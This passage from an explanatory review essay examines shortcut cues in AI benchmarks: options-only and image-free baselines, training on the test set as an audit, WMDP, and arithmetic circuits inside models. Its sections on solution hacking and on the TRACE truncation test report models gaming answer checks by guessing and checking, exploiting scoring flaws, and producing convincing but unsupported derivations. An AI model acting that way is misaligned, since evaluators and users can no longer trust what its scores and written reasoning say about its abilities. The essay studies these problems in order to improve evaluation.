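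|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Much of this removal could be due to luck. If three models guess independently on questions with $k$ options, the share of questions that at least one of them gets right is

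$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^3$$

which is 49% for five options and 58% for four. The filter would therefore discard about half of a benchmark even if its text contained no cues at all. The share would be smaller if the models tended to make the same guesses.

The scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret on their own. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This can happen because the filter keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 had already got wrong without the image, and whatever in the text misled it the first time may mislead it again. The "hard" inference items of Gururangan and colleagues had the same weakness. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures.

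The filter is meant to give a fairer ranking, and it changed the order of the models on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on both, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first. The new differences are small, about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro. Removing the same number of questions at random, for comparison, would help show whether the order changed because the textual cues were gone.

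### When the patient's history is evidence

Some questions that a model can answer without the image are good medical questions. Doctors do not diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray alone, as Zech and colleagues point out, because they also need suitable symptoms and a history. How common a disease is among similar patients is evidence too. Bayes' rule shows how to combine it with a finding $x$ in the picture:

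$$\frac{P(D \mid x)}{P(\text{not } D \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid D)}{P(x \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

The left side is the odds that the patient has disease $D$ given the finding. The last fraction is the odds before anyone looks at the image. Suppose a shadow on the lung is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. With the pneumonia rates in Zech and colleagues' data, the same shadow would mean an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and an 11% chance at NIH. A network that takes the hospital into account therefore makes better predictions for those two hospitals.

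It becomes a shortcut when people take the result to measure how well the network reads X-rays, or use the network at a hospital where the old rates do not apply. It can also mislead a doctor at the original hospital. DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a system that infers COVID-19 partly from a patient's age. He said the inference is not wrong in itself, but that a physician would expect the result to reflect signs of disease in the image. A doctor who has already considered the patient's age and treats the network's answer as independent evidence will count the age twice.

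A cue can also predict the label at every hospital and still be useless for diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so tubes are common in X-rays labelled with that condition. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube. It might then pass tests at many hospitals but miss collapsed lungs in new emergency patients, who have no tube because nobody has diagnosed them yet.

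For written questions, the right standard depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If a question describes a patient's symptoms and asks for the best treatment, answering from the description may be sound medicine, but it isn't evidence of visual skill. If the model succeeds because the correct option is worded in a characteristic way, it has shown neither medical knowledge nor visual skill. Measuring the model's accuracy without images does not distinguish these two cases.

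### Training on the test set as an audit

Brown and colleagues propose a way to separate what a model already knows from what it can learn from a benchmark's own patterns. They suggest that designers deliberately train a text-only model on the test set before they release it. The designers divide the questions into five parts, train the model on the text and correct answers of four parts, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until every question $x$ has a score $s(x)$ from a model that never trained on it. The result of the audit is the average gain over the same model before training:

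$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \big( s(x) - s_0(x) \big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $s_0(x)$ is the score before training. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, the score measures how close the answer is. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
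|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and objects in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (basic visual skills) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (questions selected to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains use question templates, and counting the answers makes their cues easy to see. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". When a CV-Bench question asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42. An ordinary test without images would not have revealed the problem in VSI-Bench. The untrained model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, about the same as on MMStar, but training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and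 only 5.4 on MMStar.

MMMU shows the opposite pattern. The text-only model learned almost nothing from its questions, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this mainly to knowledge from earlier training. That could be legitimate subject knowledge, memorised test questions or both, and the audit does not distinguish between them.

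A model can learn such cues without access to the test set. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with the VSI-Bench templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it, so the text alone was enough for most of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding.

To repair VSI-Bench, researchers wrote filters by hand for each type of question and removed 54% of the items. The trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, which widened the gap from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the improvement depended on which questions they removed. An automated version, which repeatedly removed the questions with the highest scores and reran the audit, produced a gap of 14.1 to 14.7.

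The repair widened the gap more for another video model, Cambrian-S (from 19.2 to 26.0 points). It had much less effect on the other models Brown and colleagues tested, and hardly any on those that originally scored lowest without the video. The repair also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the audit on the shortened benchmark, so it may contain new cues. A small gain in the audit also does not prove that a benchmark is free of cues, because a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. The audit uses only text, so it cannot detect cues in images, such as the side markers on X-rays.

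## Exam questions answered from the options or by guess and check

Many benchmarks for language models are exams in which the model either picks one of several options or gives a short final answer, such as a number or a formula. A program can easily mark either kind by comparing the answer with a key. The mark does not depend on how the model reached its answer, so both kinds allow Clever Hans solutions.

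### Counting words

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, tested how well a program could do on 19 language-model benchmarks by counting words. The benchmarks covered causal reasoning, moral judgement, metaphor, law and spatial reasoning, among other subjects. Within each benchmark, every item had the same possible answers, such as "true" and "false". The researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on some items and tested it on others. The classifier gives each word or pair of neighbouring words a weight and adds up the weights. Its input was the whole prompt, but a weighted sum of words cannot capture an argument, so any success must come from surface cues.

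The benchmarks differ in how many answers they offer, so the researchers measured success with Cohen's kappa, which allows for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the classifier's accuracy and $P_e$ is the accuracy expected by chance. Guessing gives a kappa of 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.2 corresponds to 60% accuracy and a kappa of 0.6 to 80%.

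The classifier's kappa was above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. It was above 0.6 on SpaceNLI, which tests inferences about where things are, and on a legal test called Corporate Lobbying. It was near or below zero on some of the others. Language models did not generally score higher on the predictable benchmarks, so these were not simply the easy ones.

To see whether language models use the same cues, Pacchiardi and colleagues split the test items into those the classifier had answered correctly and those it had got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the first group, but after correction for multiple comparisons none of the differences was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The items in the first group might also be easier for some other reason, as might the "easy" inference items of Gururangan and colleagues. Pacchiardi and colleagues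 call their evidence inconclusive and say that settling the matter would take edited items, like the mirrored arguments of Niven and Kao.

### Removing the question

A stricter test is to remove the question and show only the options, much as a hypothesis-only baseline removes the premise. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, did this with four openly available models, including LLaMA-2 and Mixtral. They used three benchmarks with four options per question: ARC (school science questions), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday situation). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The highest score was LLaMA-2's 58.5% on HellaSwag.

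Memorised test items could explain such scores. To check, the researchers kept the question but made the options useless, for example by leaving them blank or replacing all four with the correct answer. Only a model that remembered the right letter could then beat chance, and the models hardly ever did. However, this check would miss a model that had memorised the options in a different order.

Some options might also look right by themselves. The researchers had the models judge each option separately as true or false, and converted the judgements into a multiple-choice score. If $T$ is the set of options judged true, the score for a question is

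$$s = \begin{cases} 1/4 & \text{if } T \text{ is empty} \\ 1/|T| & \text{if } T \text{ contains the correct option} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they judged each option alone than when they saw all four together, so they must have been comparing the options. For instance, an even number stands out among three odd ones. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better when they judged each option alone. People wrote the right endings in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the style of a single ending may reveal whether it is right.

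The models could also guess the missing question. When the researchers told them to write a likely question and then answer it, they scored about as well as they did with the options alone. In 43 cases, LLaMA-2 chose the right ARC answer after guessing a question that one of the options could answer, and in 42% of those cases the guessed question had the same meaning as the original.

Newer models still beat chance when they see only the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 of them in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, and GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the ARC items correctly without the question. Reasoning step by step before answering raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options.

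The researchers also read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC. Some strategies were shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models used some of the knowledge that the test is meant to measure, by recalling facts about the options, ruling out false ones or working out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

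The traces may not show what produced the answers. They passed three standard checks (GPT-5, for example, could predict a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time), but a trace can be consistent with an answer without having caused it. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, which would make the missing question easier to guess.

A high options-only score therefore shows that the model did not need the question, but not that it lacks the knowledge. Some items are clearly flawed. In one ARC item, the question is which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas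 stove, the model no longer chose the correct option.

### Training on the options, and scoring free answers

Prompting a model without training it on the task can miss cues that training would reveal, as Brown and colleagues' audit showed. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on held-out items. The last column of the table gives the result on the same scale as Cohen's kappa, where 0% is guessing and 100% is a perfect score.

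| Benchmark | Guessing | Options-only accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong answers, and the cues became stronger. GoldenSwag is a part of HellaSwag that other researchers selected because models did worse on it when prompted with only the options. After training, the classifier did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. Removing the questions that a prompted model can guess may therefore leave plenty of cues for a trained one. The scores do not measure how much any particular model relies on these cues.

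Chandak and colleagues propose a method called answer matching, in which the model writes its own answer without seeing the options. A second language model then receives the question, the written answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. To check the method, they used hard questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark on which a program can verify free-form answers by fixed rules. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's pi, another measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

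| Way of scoring Qwen2.5-7B on MATH | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| A model with 1.7 billion weights matches it to a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches it to a reference | 0.98 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple-choice grading disagreed with the program, the model had picked the right option but could not produce the right answer by itself. Cues in the options may not explain all these cases. With four options, a model can also guess correctly, or rule out the three wrong answers without being able to solve the problem. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, where people had to check the free answers, answer matching agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. It also changed the ranking of several models.

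The method works only if the question has one answer that a model could produce without seeing the list. A question like "Which of the following is most likely?" has to be rewritten or dropped. Matching an answer to a reference can also be harder than checking it directly. For example, if a problem asks for any network of points that contains a loop, checking for a loop is easy, but telling whether two large networks are the same can be very hard.

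### A test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge

Cues in the options also affect tests of safety measures. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public test with four options per question. Its questions are harmless but cover subjects close to hazardous knowledge, and researchers often use them to check whether a safeguard has kept such knowledge out of a model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing text on certain biological topics from the training data. They needed to know how much of a model's score on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions came from knowledge. Choosing the longest option gave 46% accuracy. Three other language models, given the options without the questions, scored between 50% and 55%.

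All three models answered 405 of the questions correctly (31.8%), and O'Brien and colleagues removed these to leave a more robust set of 868. Luck would account for only about 20 of the 405, because three models guessing independently would all be right on one question in 64. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, since one of the models had a reported knowledge cutoff before WMDP's release.

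The table shows how O'Brien and colleagues' own models scored on the full questions, with guessing at 25%.

| Training data | All 1,273 | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

On the full set of questions, the unfiltered model scored less than seven points higher than the longest-option rule. On the robust set, its lead over guessing fell from 28 points to 18.

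The removed questions still tested more than surface cues. The stronger filter, which took biology out of the training data, lowered the score on these questions from 73.3% to 49.1%. It should have made little difference if the models had answered only by length or style. This fits the finding that models often use subject knowledge to choose between options.

The robust set probably still contains cues. When O'Brien and colleagues scored the probability of each answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their remaining lead of about nine points on the robust multiple-choice set may therefore come partly from comparing options, although the separate format is also harder. Another reason for caution is that the robust set, like GoldenSwag, was selected with models that had not been trained on the benchmark's options. Training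 on deliberately false biology texts also often raised the filtered models' scores, and the researchers suspect that these texts helped the models exploit cues in the test.

Such cues can make a model seem to know more hazardous material than it does and make a safeguard seem less effective than it is. Even without them, the test would measure factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a harmful project.

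### Solution hacking

Without options, a model can still reach the right final answer without the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, reports an early example in which language models gave correct products in multiplication although their intermediate steps could be completely wrong. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied this in mathematics, physics and chemistry and call it solution hacking. They define it as a solution with the right final answer in which a shortcut replaces the tested ability at an essential step. They apply three criteria:

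1. **Targeted crux.** The shortcut replaces a step that the problem is meant to test. Guessing a minor intermediate value does not count.
2. **Capability bypass.** The method avoids the tested ability. A valid method that merely differs from the reference solution does not count.
3. **Derivational support.** The reasoning does not establish the answer. It shows only that a guess fits some of the conditions.

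Whether trying out candidate answers counts as a hack depends on its role in the solution. Two chemistry solutions in the study both tried out candidate compounds. One first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to exclude the alternatives. The other counts as a hack because it began with a thallium salt recalled from memory and checked that its metal content was 81%, without calculating the figure for two rival salts.

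Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions written by experts. A panel of three language models read the solutions without seeing the reference answers and voted on whether each contained such a shortcut. No model voted on its own solutions. The panel flagged 28.3% of the solutions to competition problems, 37.4% of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 2.2% of those to a control set of textbook problems.

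These rates include solutions with wrong final answers, even though the definition requires a right one. The rates for harder problems also include much weaker models, such as GPT-4.1. For the strongest version in each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%, a smaller but still large increase. Difficulty is not the only factor. The panel flagged only 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a very hard physics benchmark, compared with 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that a formula is harder to find by guessing and checking than a whole number.

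### Adjusting the score

Derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA) counts an answer only if it is right and the panel did not flag the solution:

$$\text{DAA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i (1 - H_i) = A\,(1 - h)$$

Here $C_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if not, $H_i$ is 1 if the panel flagged the solution and 0 if not, $A$ is ordinary accuracy, and $h$ is the flagged share of the right answers. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 48.1%, and the panel flagged 21.0% of its right answers, so its DAA is 48.1 × 0.79, or 38.0%. Kimi-K3 has a higher DAA of 46.9 × 0.89, or 41.7%.

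| Model | Accuracy | Right answers flagged | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment depends on the panel's accuracy, so experts with doctorates in the relevant field labelled 300 solutions without knowing the panel's automatic verdicts. The panel agreed with the experts on 75% of the solutions. Labelling every solution as clean would have agreed with them on about 65%, because they found shortcuts in only 35%. The panel caught 61% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the study cannot measure how often two experts would agree.

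Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds, because the panel missed more shortcuts than it invented. That was true of the 300 solutions, but it depends on how common shortcuts are. If $t$ is the true share of solutions with a shortcut, these error rates imply that the panel flags

$$0.61\,t + 0.17\,(1 - t)$$

of them, which is less than $t$ only when $t$ is above about 30%. Below that, false alarms outnumber misses. A 17% false-alarm rate would be enough to produce all the flags on Kimi-K3's right answers and most of those on GPT-5.5's. The actual rate is probably lower, because the researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions among the 300, and the panel flagged almost nothing on the textbook problems. When they corrected for this selection, using an earlier version of the judge, the estimated rates went up in all three subjects.

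The evidence that shortcuts are common on hard problems is fairly good, but the reversal between GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 is much less certain. Each model attempted about 320 problems. GPT-5.5 originally led by about four problems, and Kimi-K3 led by about twelve after the adjustment. Errors by the panel could produce that difference.

The panel's errors may also favour models that write convincingly. Ren and colleagues found that an earlier version of the judge tended to accept text that looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had done the work. One model claimed to have proved a number prime by exhaustive checking. An expert did the arithmetic and found it was 23² × 1867.

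### Six primes

One of the study's main examples may deserve full credit. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root (about 200,162), tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because a numerical search replaced the intended number-theoretic derivation.

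The search does prove the answer, so it meets the third criterion, that the reasoning must establish the answer. Every whole number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order, so if six primes multiply to the given number, no other six can. Ren and colleagues themselves accept testing candidates when it is a recognised method and the check is conclusive. Estimating the size of the primes and searching nearby is also what a sensible person with a computer would do. The only possible objection is that the problem was meant to test something else, which a solver cannot know from the problem.

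In a clearer example of theirs, a model was asked for the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula as known, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and then applied it to 1,038. Three small cases cannot show that the formula holds for every even number of points, so the solution does not prove the answer, even if the answer is right.

Ren and colleagues also tried to prevent shortcuts by prompting GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to derive their answers and allowing them to say when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, DAA fell from 34.7% to 31.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The researchers infer that the models could not have derived most of the answers they had reached by shortcuts. But the strict prompt also suppressed some sound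 work, as in physics, where DAA fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. On competition mathematics, a milder prompt raised DAA from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models had apparently used shortcuts on some problems whose answers they could derive.

### Grading the whole proof

A proof grader checks whether the written argument is valid and does not need to decide which method the problem was meant to test. The search for the six primes would pass if its primality tests were sound, but the formula for the tour would fail.

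Ren and colleagues cite several 2025 studies in which experts graded models' proofs for mathematics competition problems. Models that scored well on final answers could still write proofs with broken logic or unjustified assumptions. In another 2025 study, on inequalities, the best models' accuracy dropped substantially when graders checked every step. These results show that there was a gap between answers and proofs in 2025, but not how large it is for 2026 models.

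Checking individual steps can miss hacks and flag honest solutions. Ren and colleagues ran an automatic step checker on 226 solutions with right answers. It passed 14.7% of the solutions their judge had flagged as hacks, because a search can be free of errors at every step. It also flagged 53.0% of the honest solutions for small errors. Grading the whole proof avoids both problems, but it takes expert time and suits only problems that ask for an argument.

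### Cutting the reasoning short

All these methods rely on what the model wrote, which may be a justification composed after the model already had its answer. MCML's *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), a research summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, describes a test called TRACE that measures whether the answer depended on the reasoning. The researchers cut the model's written reasoning off at several points, such as after 20% or 40%, and make the model answer at once. They repeat this several times at each point and average the scores. If $r(u)$ is the average score when the model keeps a fraction $u$ of its reasoning, the result is the area under the curve:

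$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 r(u)\, du$$

If a model needs its reasoning, it scores poorly until near the end, so the area is small. If it already gives the right answer after the first few lines, the area is large, and the remaining text does little to produce the answer. In mathematics and coding tasks, models that exploited a hint or a flaw in the scoring succeeded much earlier than models that solved the problem. According to MCML, TRACE detected the exploiting models more reliably than existing monitoring methods.

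An early right answer can also mean that the problem was easy for the model, so the test needs a comparison with honest solutions to similar problems. The test would probably not detect the kind of search used for the six primes, because a model that tries candidates does not have the answer until the search ends.

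## How language models add and subtract

Researchers have studied how language models do short sums by looking inside the network instead of relying on what the model writes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models use a general procedure, like the column method that children learn, or recall sums from their training text. They concluded that the models do neither and instead combine many simple numerical rules, which the researchers call a "bag of heuristics".

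Their running example is "226 − 68 =", which they gave to Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta with about eight billion weights. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. Llama3-8B has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so this prompt has four tokens and the answer, 158, has one. The model must produce the answer in a single step, without written working. When both numbers were between 0 and 300, it got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right.

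### Swapping activity between two runs

The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates it in 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each of which produces a single number called its activation. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the final token, here "=", to score every possible next token, and it answers with the token that scores highest.

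To find the parts that matter, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the activity of every part. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one part with the recording. If this makes 158 less likely, or makes the other problem's answer (38) more likely, the part was carrying information that the answer depends on. They measured the effect as

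$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q_{\text{other}}}{p_{\text{other}}} + \frac{p_{\text{orig}}}{q_{\text{orig}}}\right) - 1$$

Here $p$ is a probability before the swap and $q$ is the probability after it. The subscripts stand for the answers to the original problem and the other problem. A part with no influence scores 0.

The results suggest that the calculation runs in three stages:

1. At the tokens for the two numbers, the MLP in the first layer adds information about each number. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, for example, and another to numbers ending in 8.
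2. A few attention heads copy this information to the "=" token. A head in layer 16 copies the first number, a head in layer 15 copies the second, and a head in layer 2 copies the minus sign.
3. The MLPs in the second half of the network use this information to raise the score of the right answer.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to extract the answer from the model's lists of numbers. The classifiers succeeded only at the "=" token, and only from layer 16 onwards, which fits this order.

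The parts involved form a circuit, a small subset of the network that performs the task. To test whether the circuit is enough, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of every part outside it with that part's average over all the arithmetic prompts. This removes any information about the particular problem. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{NL_{\text{circuit}} - NL_{\text{none}}}{NL_{\text{model}} - NL_{\text{none}}}$$

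$NL$ is the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any token. The subscripts stand for the network with only the circuit intact, nothing intact, and everything intact. Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit does no better than the averages and 1 if it does as well as the whole network.

The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. This measure gives almost full credit when the right answer scores just below the top answer, so 0.96 does not mean that the circuit solved 96% of the problems. The researchers used only problems that the whole model had solved, so the figure does not cover the model's errors.

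Later work found some of the same parts. *All for One* (2025) also locates mental arithmetic at the last token. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adapts a circuit from that paper for sums of three numbers in Llama-3-8B. This circuit includes the two heads that copy the numbers in "226 − 68 =".

### How 158 gets the highest score

Within the later MLPs, Nikankin and colleagues looked at individual neurons. Roughly speaking, the neurons contribute to the score of a possible answer $r$ by simple addition:

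$$s(r) = \sum_n h_n\, v_n(r)$$

Here $h_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on this problem, and $v_n(r)$ is how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of $r$ when it is active. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. This neuron alone cannot single out 158, but other neurons follow other rules.

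| Type of rule | A neuron of this type is active for |
|---|---|
| Range | subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | subtractions with a result divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | additions with a result ending in 64 |
| Identical numbers | subtractions of a number from itself |
| Several results | divisions with the result 4, 5 or 7 |

Suppose one group of neurons raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers with a 5 in the tens place. Many wrong answers get higher scores from one or two of these groups, but only 158 does from all three. Some neurons respond to just one of the numbers in the problem. For example, a neuron may respond when the first number is even. These neurons mostly pass information to later neurons rather than raising an answer's score directly.

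About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

### Removing the rules

The researchers labeled the neurons by comparing two lists of problems for each neuron and each candidate rule. One list contained all the problems that fit the rule. The other contained the same number of problems, the ones the neuron affected most. If the lists shared at least 60% of their problems, the researchers gave the neuron that rule's label. Of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation (200 in each of 16 layers), 91% received at least one label.

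The labels are rough, since a neuron can get a label even if it misses two fifths of the problems its rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the categories by looking at activity patterns, and they acknowledge that they may have imposed human ideas on the model. They therefore tested whether the labels predict what happens when neurons are removed.

The researchers switched off all the neurons labelled with a given rule and tested the model on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, more than on the others. According to the researchers, the model still solved most of these problems because each one fits several rules, so the remaining neurons still push the model towards the right answer, and because some neurons had never responded to every problem that fit their rule.

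In another experiment, the researchers chose the neurons separately for each problem, using all the rules the problem fits. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose labels did not apply. The researchers can therefore use the labels to identify which neurons matter for a problem they have not yet tried, which is better evidence than the 91% figure.

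Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model solved with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. However, the neurons' combined contribution to the score of the right answer was slightly lower on those problems. This difference was small, so it probably explains only some of the errors.

The researchers also studied how the rules develop, using copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during training. The copies ranged from step 23,000, the earliest that did arithmetic reasonably well, to the final step, 143,000. The neurons took on their final roles gradually. In the earlier copies, the neurons that kept their roles to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what the rules contributed. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy, so the researchers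 found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

However, the fully trained Pythia model solved only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions with numbers up to 300, so its training history may not show how a model that subtracts well, such as Llama3-8B, learned to do so.

### Numbers as positions on circles

Other researchers describe the calculation in terms of geometry. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined small transformers trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour dial. These networks represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining angles. On a circle with period $T$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi a/T$, and the positions of $a$ and $b$ determine the position of their sum:

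$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T}$$

A similar identity gives the sine. The method works for every pair of numbers, so it is a general algorithm for modular addition. But these networks only performed modular addition, and Nikankin and colleagues note that the result may not extend to large general-purpose models.

In 2024, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found that such circular components, known as Fourier features, were essential for addition in a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for them in three language models without extra training in arithmetic. They propose that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

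$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$ places these nine values in the model's much longer list of numbers. The circles have periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-2 circle distinguishes odd from even, and the period-10 circle gives the last digit.

In GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a + b$, which the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn into scores for possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name other researchers had given to the small networks' method.

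To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on a sum with a different first number, then put back information about the original number. Restoring the full representation raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Restoring only the part that the helix captures raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial curve. The helix did less well on some other operations. For multiplication by 1.5, it restored 5.16 of a possible 7.86, less than a general-purpose statistical summary (6.65), so it seems to leave out something that multiplication needs.

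### Two paths for 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described another method of addition in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the answer is near 92. A parallel path uses only the last digits. It contains a feature (a pattern of activity with a recognisable meaning) that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

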